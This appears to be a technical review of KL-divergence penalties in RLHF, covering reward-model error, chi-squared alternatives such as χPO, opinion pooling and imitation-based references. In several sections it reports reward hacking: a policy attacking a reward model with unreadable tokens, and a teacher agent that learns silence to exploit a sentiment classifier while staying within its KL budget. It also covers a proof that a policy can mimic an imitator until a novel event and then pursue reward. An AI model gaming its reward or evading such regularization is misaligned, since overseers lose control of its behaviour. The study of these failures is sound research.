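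The theory predicts the collapse, but heavy tails may not be the only cause. Raising a score of 3 to the 8th power gives 6,561, so a penalty with β = 1 becomes far weaker relative to the reward for high-scoring responses.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a Skywork reward model directly, passing it token sequences that need not form readable text. The KL-penalized policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than those of the Rényi-penalized policies, and the KL-penalized policy's score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The experiment is weak evidence for this particular failure because it measured tails under the trained policy, while the theorem concerns tails under the reference policy. But it shows that a reward model with well-behaved scores on ordinary text can give extreme scores on other token sequences.

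The forum post predicts that heavy tails will matter more for agents whose rewards depend on real-world outcomes. Financial returns and wealth are heavy-tailed, and agents that exploit flaws in physics simulators often reach values thousands of times the normal range. If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a small divergence does not limit how far the true reward can rise or fall.

### When light tails are not enough

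Gao and colleagues observed a decline in true reward that light-tailed, independent errors should not cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true reward, and that responses with large errors tend to have low true reward. They also mention the possibility that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavy-tailed errors and the open models Kwa and colleagues tested do not.

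Selecting for higher scores can stop raising true reward even when the reward model's errors average zero at every level of true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses without error if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Raising the selection threshold further cannot lift the average true reward of the selected responses above 1.

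Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found signs of a similar pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but incorrect responses' scores often varied more. When they do, and scores are normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring response favors correct responses if there are few samples but incorrect ones if there are very many.

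The same competition occurs under a KL penalty. Suppose that the reference policy answers correctly half the time, that correct answers score one point higher on average, and that the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.2 for incorrect ones. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β − 0.22/β²), which gives these calculated results:

| β | Correct answers |
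|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.44 | 76% |
| 0.22 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.0006% |

Accuracy peaks at β = 0.44, which is the difference between the two variances divided by the difference between the two means. At half that value, the entire gain disappears. The limit on the overestimate holds at every β, but when β is small, the minimum true reward it guarantees is below the untrained model's. A test for heavy tails would not detect this problem, because both groups of scores are normally distributed.

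## Does distance from the reference track how wrong the reward is?

Developers often train a reward model on labeled responses sampled from the reference policy. The rarer a response is under the reference, the fewer labels it has, so the reward model is least certain about the responses that a policy reaches by moving away from the reference. This is the best case for the penalty because penalizing distance also penalizes uncertainty, although KL divergence is not the measure of distance that matches this uncertainty.

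### Counting labels

Suppose developers collect n labels on responses sampled from π₀, and each label equals the true reward plus independent noise with standard deviation s. A response y receives about n·π₀(y) labels, so the average of its labels has variance s²/(n·π₀(y)). A policy's estimated value is Σ π(y)·r̂(y). The errors of different responses are independent, so this estimate has variance

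Σ π(y)²·s²/(n·π₀(y)) = (s²/n)·C(π), with C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y).

C(π) is the coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses sampled from the new policy π. It equals 1 for the reference policy π₀ and is larger for every other policy. C(π) − 1 is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y).

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that has become 1,000 times more probable counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the coverage average. The table shows the effect for a policy that writes one particular response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

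| Reference probability of the response | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Standard error, relative to the reference policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 250 | 16 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 250,000 | 500 |

Making the response ten times rarer adds about 1.15 nats to the divergence but roughly triples the standard error. Two policies with the same KL divergence can also have very different standard errors. Suppose a policy keeps only a set of responses that make up 6.3% of the reference policy's output, in their original proportions. Its divergence is also 2.76 nats, but its coverage coefficient is 16, so its standard error is only four times the reference policy's. The coverage coefficient is always at least exp(KL), but it has no upper bound that depends only on KL.

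Comparisons between responses can produce even larger errors than direct ratings. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. If the third response wins that comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, fitting the Bradley–Terry model exactly puts its score infinitely far above the first's, because no finite lead makes the observed win certain. The tilted policy then always writes the third response, whatever the value of β. Zhu and colleagues correct the reward model rather than the policy. During training, they gradually replace the annotators' labels with the reward model's own predictions, so rarely compared pairs have little influence on the scores.

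A language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so we can't take the label count literally. It makes more sense for groups of responses that the reward model scores alike. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general measure, which is how much two candidate reward functions can differ on a response if they nearly match on the reference policy's samples. When every response needs its own labels, this measure reduces to 1/π₀(y) for a given prompt. If the reward model generalizes well, an unusual rewording of a common answer can be far from the reference and still have an accurate score.

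The variance formula also covers only random noise. Systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, can be just as large for common responses as for rare ones.

### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to a reward model and that developers should penalize χ² divergence instead. Their argument rests on an inequality that doesn't require independent errors. Let M be the reward model's mean squared error on samples from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

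E_π[ε] ≤ √(C(π)·M).

The coverage coefficient therefore limits how much worse the reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on the reference policy's. The inequality holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as M is finite.

In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates 1% of responses by 2 points, M is 0.04. Training with a KL penalty at β = 0.2 raises the share of those responses to 60%, which gives a coverage coefficient of 36. The inequality limits the average error to 1.202, and the actual average is 1.200. The KL bound was invalid in this example when calculated with the measured standard deviation of the errors.

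For any β, √(C(π)·M) is at most (β/2)·C(π) + M/(2β), so

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·C(π) − M/(2β).

This has the same form as the guarantee for the KL penalty, with (β/2)·C(π) in place of β·KL. Huang and colleagues define χ² divergence as (C(π) − 1)/2, so the new penalty is β times the χ² divergence plus a constant.

The policy that maximizes the χ²-penalized objective satisfies

π(y)/π₀(y) = 1 + (r̂(y) − m̂)/β,

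where m̂ is the average score under the reference policy. (If this would make some probabilities negative, they become zero and the constant changes.) The ratio now grows linearly with the score, not exponentially. In the example with β = 0.2, the share of overrated responses rises from 1% to 6%, compared with 60% under the KL penalty.

That comparison favors χ² because it uses the same β for both penalties. A KL penalty with β = 0.55 would also hold the share to about 6%.

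### The one-line change

Huang and colleagues build their method on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In the tilted policy, β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals the response's score up to a constant, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO therefore replaces each score with this expression, which acts as an implicit reward, and adjusts the policy until the implicit rewards fit the annotators' choices.

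Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). The new function corresponds to a penalty that adds the χ² and KL divergences. χPO also clips the difference between the two scores. A χ² penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the policy then no longer determines their scores. The KL term prevents this, but its weight can be very small without changing the guarantee, because the χ² term protects against overestimated rewards.

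If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty allows training to multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11. Suppose the reference policy writes a response once in a thousand samples and the reward model scores it one point above all the others. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy writes it 96% of the time and the mixed-penalty policy writes it 0.9% of the time. The mixed penalty's lower limit protects against a scoring error, but it also holds back a rare response that really is the best.

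### What the guarantee covers

A short argument shows what the χ² penalty achieves. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the χ²-penalized score, and let π* be any policy to compare it with. The true reward of π̂ is at least its penalized score minus M/(2β). That penalized score is at least as high as the one for π*, because π̂ maximizes it. Finally, the scores underrate π* by at most √(C(π*)·M). Putting these together, π̂ falls short of π* in true reward by at most

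√(C(π*)·M) + (β/2)·C(π*) + M/(2β).

Setting β = √(M/C(π*)) makes this 2·√(C(π*)·M). If M falls in proportion to 1/n, the shortfall falls as √(C(π*)/n).

The guarantee does not depend on C(π̂), the coverage of π̂ itself, because the penalty already accounts for it. The trained policy therefore cannot gain by moving to responses with few labels. A KL penalty is too small to ensure this, since C(π̂) can be far larger than the KL divergence. Without a large enough penalty, the guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could have produced.

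Theorists call a guarantee that depends only on the comparison policy's coverage "single-policy concentrability". Huang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for χPO. Their bound requires 125 times as many comparisons to come within a given margin of a policy with a coverage coefficient of 250 as it does for a policy with a coefficient of 2. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because when one response is much better than another, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

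The proof assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the language model can represent the optimal policy. The best rate also requires a β that depends on the comparison policy's coverage. The Bradley–Terry assumption matters because it gives every response a score. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee if preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

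### Can a better β rescue the KL penalty?

A larger β also restrains a KL-penalized policy, so the case against KL has to hold for every β. Huang and colleagues construct an example with four responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to A, 1/(2n) to each of B and C, and the rest to D. The true reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for D. One of B and C has a true reward of 1 and the other has 0, and the reward model can represent only these two ways of assigning the rewards.

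Developers collect n comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. When n is large, there is about a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the reward model may learn the wrong one. If it does, and β is 1/(2·ln n), the KL-penalized policy produces the worthless response about half the time, and more often if β is smaller.

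With only this prompt, setting β = 1/ln n would solve the problem, since the policy would lose only about 1/√n compared with always writing A. The full proof therefore adds a second, equally common prompt so that no single β works well for both. On the second prompt, A is better than the other responses by only ln 2/(2·ln n), and the KL-penalized policy writes A at most two thirds of the time when β is at least 1/(2·ln n).

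The table gives the average loss compared with always writing A, in the unlucky case where the reward model is wrong. The figures are calculated from the example.

| Comparisons (n) | KL penalty, best β | Mixed penalty, β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00006 |

Under the KL penalty, the loss still shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. But Huang and colleagues prove that in this construction it shrinks no faster than 1/ln n at any β, while χPO's loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. With a thousand comparisons, χPO's advantage is modest.

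Shrinkage would also solve this example, without a χ² penalty. If B and C are equally likely to be the good response and the data don't help distinguish them, each has a posterior mean of 0.5, the same as A. With these means, a KL-penalized policy with a very small β would write A, B and C in their reference proportions on the first prompt and A on the second. Its average reward would match that of always writing A. The failure arises when the reward model's scores for B and C come from a guess about which is good, instead of from these means.

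When each response has its own labels, shrinkage can also use the label counts. In the normal model, the weight on a response's estimate becomes

λ(y) = n·π₀(y)·τ² / (n·π₀(y)·τ² + s²).

With 1,000 labels and s = τ, this is 0.99 for a response with reference probability 0.1, 0.5 for one with probability 0.001, and 0.001 for one with probability 0.000001. A designer who trusts the prior can rely on these shrunken scores, while one without such a prior can use the χ² penalty to get a guarantee that holds whatever the true rewards are.

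### Summarization results

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training a one-billion-parameter language model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
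| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and the difference between the methods there is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty. At β = 0.005, DPO nearly always loses to the baseline, while χPO still wins about half of its comparisons.

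χPO is therefore much less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but its best result is barely better than DPO's. Part of the difference at a given β comes from the strength of the penalty and not its shape. χPO adds a χ² term to the KL term, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. Comparing the two at equal divergence would separate these effects.

### When KL regularization speeds learning

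Other theoretical work seems to point the other way, finding that a KL penalty reduces the data needed to learn a good policy. The reason is that, as the Bayesian derivation showed, a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. When the errors ε in the scores are small, training on those scores produces a shortfall of about Var(ε)/(2β), with the variance taken over the optimal policy's responses. This variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of labels, so the shortfall does too. Without a penalty, choosing the wrong response can produce a shortfall as large as the error itself, which falls only as 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many.

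Zhao and colleagues prove the faster rate for learning from a fixed set of noisy rewards, provided that the data cover the optimal policy well. They also prove that, with a KL penalty, the number of labels must grow in proportion to a measure of that coverage. Their algorithm handles uncertainty by subtracting an estimate of it from each score, not through the KL penalty, which it applies to the lowered scores. For a class of penalties that includes χ², they prove the fast rate without the coverage condition or the subtraction. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a similar fast rate for the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged, again using an algorithm that is pessimistic about uncertain scores.

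*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses an action and sees a noisy reward in each of T rounds. With a strong enough penalty, the total shortfall on the penalized objective grows only as a power of ln T, compared with √T for a weak one. The algorithm raises the scores of uncertain actions, whereas a pessimistic one would lower them. This works because the learner will try an overrated action and see its real reward, a correction that a policy trained against a fixed reward model doesn't get.

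These results measure success on the penalized objective. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a small penalized shortfall might not be optimal when judged by reward alone. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much the choice of objective affects the number of samples needed. The paper studies multi-step tasks in which the learner knows the rewards but must estimate how its actions change the situation, so reward error plays no part. To reach a penalized shortfall of g, the number of samples must grow as 1/(g·max(g, β)). For g = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is a tenth of what the task would need without a penalty.

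The saving disappears if the penalty is used only to find the policy with the highest reward. In that case β must be small enough for the penalized optimum to be close to the unpenalized one, and Liu shows that the requirement returns to 1/g². A strong penalty, by contrast, makes the target easy to reach. For single responses with rewards between 0 and 1, the untrained reference policy falls short of the penalized optimum by at most 1/(8β), so at β = 2.5 it comes within 0.05 without any labels.

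The faster rates do not contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, who measure true reward without subtracting a penalty. The rates benefit a designer with a positive β₀, who values closeness to the reference for its own sake and therefore wants to maximize the penalized objective. But they provide little information about how well the penalty guards against reward error, which is all some designers use it for.

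### Distance from the labeled data

Developers also train on comparisons of responses from other models. A response y then receives about n·π_data(y) labels, where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses. In the coverage coefficient, π_data replaces π₀, so a policy can be close to the reference and still produce responses that nobody labeled.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tests χPO in this situation on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models, including GPT-4. The paper's own method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data with a cautious version of DPO, then bases each response's probability on the lowest that any of these policies assigns to it. A third method adds a term to DPO for imitating example responses. The table shows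 how often each method's best checkpoint beat the initial model.

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO still improved both models considerably, although its guarantee does not apply to data from other models. PEPO's guarantee does not require knowing where the data came from, but Barla and colleagues prove it only for a simplified setting in which every prompt and response is learned separately. Picking each method's best checkpoint also hides how quickly its results worsen with further training, which was where χPO had its largest advantage over DPO.

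*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared χ² and KL divergence in five environments, including RLHF and a simulated task of controlling blood glucose. χ² often did better than KL at preventing reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward. For tasks with many steps, comparing how often the trained policy and the reference policy reach each situation also helped, instead of comparing only their choices within a situation. In the glucose task, a penalty on individual choices may not be enough, while a penalty based on the situations reached directly limits how far glucose levels move from those under the reference policy.

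In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace distance from the reference with a test of whether a response resembles the reward model's training data. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in that data. Policy training then gives the lowest possible value to any token that the model classifies as unsupported by the data. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, however far the policy moves from the reference.

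In one experiment, resemblance to the training data tracked reward error. A larger reward model supplied the true reward, and smaller ones learned from its labels. The researchers collected responses written during training and compared each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The smaller reward models picked the better response 75.9% of the time when the responses resembled the training data and 58.1% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. Responses that did not resemble the training data became more common as training went on.

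Under Dai and colleagues' method, the true reward kept rising during training at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall for policies trained with a KL penalty. The KL penalty was too loose in some directions and too strict in others, because the region near the reference policy did not match the region where the reward model was accurate. But even on supported responses, the reward models were wrong about a quarter of the time, and a method that leaves their scores unchanged cannot correct those errors. Dai and colleagues also assume a well-trained reward model, and their main experiments used labels from a model, which are more consistent than human labels.

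## What must the reference policy know to serve as a prior?

If a reward model is as wrong near the reference policy as far from it, staying close to the reference policy doesn't avoid the reward model's errors. The penalty can still help if the reference policy's probabilities carry information about which responses are good. The reference policy then provides a second estimate of which responses are good, which can also be wrong, and the strength of the penalty determines how much weight each estimate gets.

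### Pooling two opinions

Statisticians often combine experts' probabilities in a logarithmic opinion pool. The pool raises each expert's probabilities to a power, called the expert's weight, then multiplies the results across experts and rescales them to sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, the pool's log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are the weighted sum of the experts' log-odds. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives a probability of 0.1% and another gives 50%. A pool with weights of one half gives about 3%, while a plain average would give about 25%.

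Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, point out that the tilted policy has this form. The reward model's "opinion" is exp(r̂(y)), rescaled to sum to one. The reference policy has a weight of 1 and the reward model has a weight of 1/β. Wang and his coauthors let both weights vary:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^a · exp(b·r̂(y)).

KL-penalized training sets the reference policy's weight, a, to 1 and the reward's weight, b, to 1/β. If a is 0, the reference policy's relative probabilities don't affect the pool. A negative weight on either source reverses that source's ranking of responses.

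Traditional pools average the experts' evidence because their weights sum to one. With such weights, updating every expert on new evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating, which *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes as an advantage. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) asks whether adding the evidence would be better, since the pool would then use all of it.

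The tilted policy with β = 1 adds the reward to the reference policy's log-probability, which is right when the two rest on independent evidence. If both rest on the same fact, and that fact justifies tripling the odds of response A, the tilted policy counts it twice and raises the odds ninefold.

### The best weights

Wang and colleagues work out the best weights for questions with two possible answers, one of them right. Let L₀ be the logarithm of the right answer's probability under the reference policy divided by the wrong answer's. Let L_r be the right answer's lead in reward score. Either lead is negative when that opinion favors the wrong answer. Suppose that, across questions, the two leads are jointly normal with means μ = (μ₀, μ_r) and covariance matrix Σ. The pool ranks the right answer first when a·L₀ + b·L_r is positive, which happens with probability

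Φ((a·μ₀ + b·μ_r) / √Var(a·L₀ + b·L_r)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is highest when the weights (a, b) are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ.

If the leads are independent, with variances σ₀² and σ_r², the variance of the weighted sum is a²σ₀² + b²σ_r². Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero shows that μ₀/(a·σ₀²) must equal μ_r/(b·σ_r²), so

a/b = (μ₀/μ_r) · (σ_r²/σ₀²).

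When a is fixed at 1, the ratio a/b is β, so the best β grows in proportion to the variance of the reward model's lead. In the shrinkage model, noise could only multiply an existing coefficient β₀, so a penalty was of no use when β₀ = 0. Here noise justifies a penalty by itself, because the reference policy supplies information that the reward model lacks. But if μ₀ is zero, meaning the reference policy favors right answers no more than wrong ones, the best weight on it is zero however noisy the reward is.

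The formula gives only the ratio of the weights, but Bayes' rule also gives their size. If both answers are equally likely to be right before we consult the two opinions, the correct log-odds use a = 2μ₀/σ₀² and b = 2μ_r/σ_r². The weight on the reference policy, a, is then 1 when μ₀ = σ₀²/2. In this model, that is also when the reference policy is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. A calibrated reference policy with independent errors can therefore serve as a prior without adjustment. With β = σ_r²/(2μ_r), the tilted policy then gives each answer its actual probability of being right.

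Correlated errors change the weights. With a correlation of ρ between the two leads, the ratio becomes

a/b = (μ₀σ_r² − ρσ₀σ_rμ_r) / (μ_rσ₀² − ρσ₀σ_rμ₀).

The table gives calculated values for a calibrated reference policy with μ₀ = 2 and σ₀ = 2. On its own, this policy ranks the right answer first 84.1% of the time. The reward model's mean lead is also 2. Accuracy is how often the pool ranks the right answer first.

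| σ_r | Best β, independent | Accuracy | Best β, ρ = 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 98.7% | 0 | 97.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 92.1% | 1 | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 88.5% | 6 | 84.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 86.8% | infinite | 84.1% |

When the errors are correlated, the reward model tends to be wrong on the same questions as the reference policy, so each corrects fewer of the other's mistakes, and the better of the two gets most of the weight. In the last row, the reward model alone would be right 69% of the time, but combining it with the reference policy is no more accurate than using the reference policy alone. If the reward model were any noisier, its best weight would be negative.

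Adding more opinions does not remove the errors they share, as with ensembles of reward models. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for equally good experts, which implies that experts with a correlation of 0.5, however many there are, do no better than two independent ones.

Noise does not determine how large the two weights should be together. Doubling both keeps the same answer most probable, but the policy gives that answer more often. In the second row of the table, when the errors are independent, sampling from the calibrated probabilities is right about 88% of the time, while always choosing the more probable answer is right 92.1% of the time. A designer who wants only accuracy should therefore raise both weights without limit. KL-penalized training cannot do this, because a is fixed at 1. Lowering β makes the policy more decisive, but it also shifts influence from the reference policy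 to the reward model.

### A reward of adjustable accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested the two weights on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Their reference policy was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. It answered with a single letter, so they could compute the pool exactly. They paired the model with an artificial reward that favored the right answer at a rate they controlled. They fitted a and b on 200 questions and tested them on the other 4,041.

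Sampling from the reference policy gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most probable letter gave 66.1%. This 2.7-point gain came entirely from sharper choices, without any reward. The fitted pool of the reference policy and the reward generally did better than either alone.

When the reward was very accurate, the fitted weight on the reference policy was close to zero. At moderate accuracy, that weight was larger, as the noise formula predicts. When the reward's accuracy fell below 40%, roughly the accuracy of random guessing on these questions, the fitted weight on the reward became negative, and the pool's accuracy rose again as the reward got worse.

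Bayes' rule explains the change of sign. Suppose a question has k options and the reward marks the right one with probability q. If its errors are spread evenly over the other options, the mark should add ln(q(k−1)/(1−q)) to the log-probability of the marked option. With three options, that is 2.89 at q = 0.9, 1.10 at q = 0.6, zero at q = 1/3, and −1.50 at q = 0.1, where the mark is good evidence against the option.

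A KL penalty with a positive β can at most ignore such a reward. When Wang and colleagues fixed a at 1 and ruled out negative weights, the reward's weight fell to zero at 40% accuracy and below. Khalaf and colleagues use essentially the same method to tune β on labeled data. Detecting a reward that is worse than chance also requires labels, which here came from the 200 calibration questions. The artificial reward erred at a set rate regardless of which questions were hard for the reference policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about correlated errors.

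A second experiment involved such correlations, because the opinions came from four language models. One of them wrote up to 200 answers to each grade-school math problem. The experiment used no separate reward model and always selected the answer with the highest pooled score, a weighted combination of the four models' average log-probabilities per token. The table compares three ways of choosing the weights, again with 200 calibration problems.

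| Model writing the answers | Sampling alone | Equal weights | Σ⁻¹μ | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 43.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 83.7% | 84.3% |

The formula came close to the fitted weights in three cases but failed for Gemma, where the covariance matrix was nearly singular, so small errors in estimating it could produce large errors in the weights. The two weakest models, Gemma and Qwen2, had little fitted weight in the pools of their own responses, so generating the responses did not make a model good at evaluating them. In Gemma's pool, the weight was −0.04 for Gemma and about 34 for Phi, the strongest of the four models. In Qwen2's pool, it was −2.4 for Qwen2 and about 35 for Phi.

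### Do the reference and the reward share errors?

Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model, often one from the same family as the policy. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for traces of the original model in ten leading reward models. They compared the scores these models gave to possible answers to prompts such as one asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The log-probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any reward training.

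Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical human preferences. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but did not close with about 77,000 comparisons. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Since the human judgments were the same, at least some of the remaining difference must be reward error. A reference policy from the same family as the reward model shares the preference behind that error, so staying close to the policy does not correct it.

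*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect on 4,800 responses. For each of ten language models, it calculated how probable each response was under that model relative to the others, then correlated this relative probability with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the language models.

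These are correlations between scores and probabilities, not between errors, and some of the association could reflect real quality. If the errors had the same correlations, the best β in the last row of the first table above would rise from 4 to 4.75 at a correlation of 0.1, and to 16 at 0.4. A shared origin may also have benefits. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF went better when the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.

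### Imitators in new situations

A reference policy that accurately predicts good behavior on familiar prompts may predict it poorly on unfamiliar ones. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* analyzes this problem for a reference policy trained to imitate a trusted one, such as that of careful humans. A policy might stay close to the imitator while behaving in ways the humans never would.

This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose that the humans never take some harmful action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the humans from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans. Even a policy that always takes the harmful action has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

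Cohen and colleagues prove that in new situations, better training does very little to lower the 1%, even for an ideal imitator. They use Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that covers every computable model of the data. Each model gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, so simpler models start with more weight.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the first occurrence of some event E. It shows that a policy with nearly the highest achievable reward then has a small KL divergence from the imitator. The proof has three steps:

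1. Take any program that predicts the humans' actions, and write a modified version that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then follows a policy that seeks high reward. The modification adds Δ bits, enough to describe the reward function, the event E, a number that tells the program when its search for a good policy can stop, and some fixed code.
2. The modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. As long as E has not occurred, both versions have predicted the data equally well, so no amount of data changes the ratio.
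3. Adding up over all programs, the modified versions hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. After E, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is then at most Δ·ln 2 nats. If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the limit is 13.9 nats, however many steps the policy takes afterwards. When reward accumulates at every step, the reward gained by switching exceeds the penalty in a long enough run, for any fixed β. The policy can also imitate the humans without incurring a KL penalty until a suitable event occurs.

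E must be new, so more training data helps only by ruling out simple events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, there is always a large round number that a clock has not yet reached, and the event of reaching it takes few bits to describe.

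The theorem is about an imitator that no computer can run, and the behavior it describes is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is bad. It also depends on situations being new. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that in simpler tasks, where the same kinds of situation recur, the KL divergence between the expert and an imitator trained on N demonstrations, measured over whole trajectories, shrinks at a rate of about 1/N. As demonstrations are added in such tasks, a penalty toward the imitator comes to resemble a penalty toward the expert.

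### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to see whether the mechanism appears in practice. The reference policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were.

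The experiments first used a fixed penalty, which was hard to tune. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The experiments then switched to a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to be silent too and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation.

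In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time. When training continued with conversations twice as long and the same total budget, the divergence per token halved, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy still behaves like the reference.

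A policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they did not measure it, that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was closer to Mixtral than to the human text Mixtral had learned from, as the theory predicts. The theorem also relies on reward-seeking itself having a short description. The experiment does not test this, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

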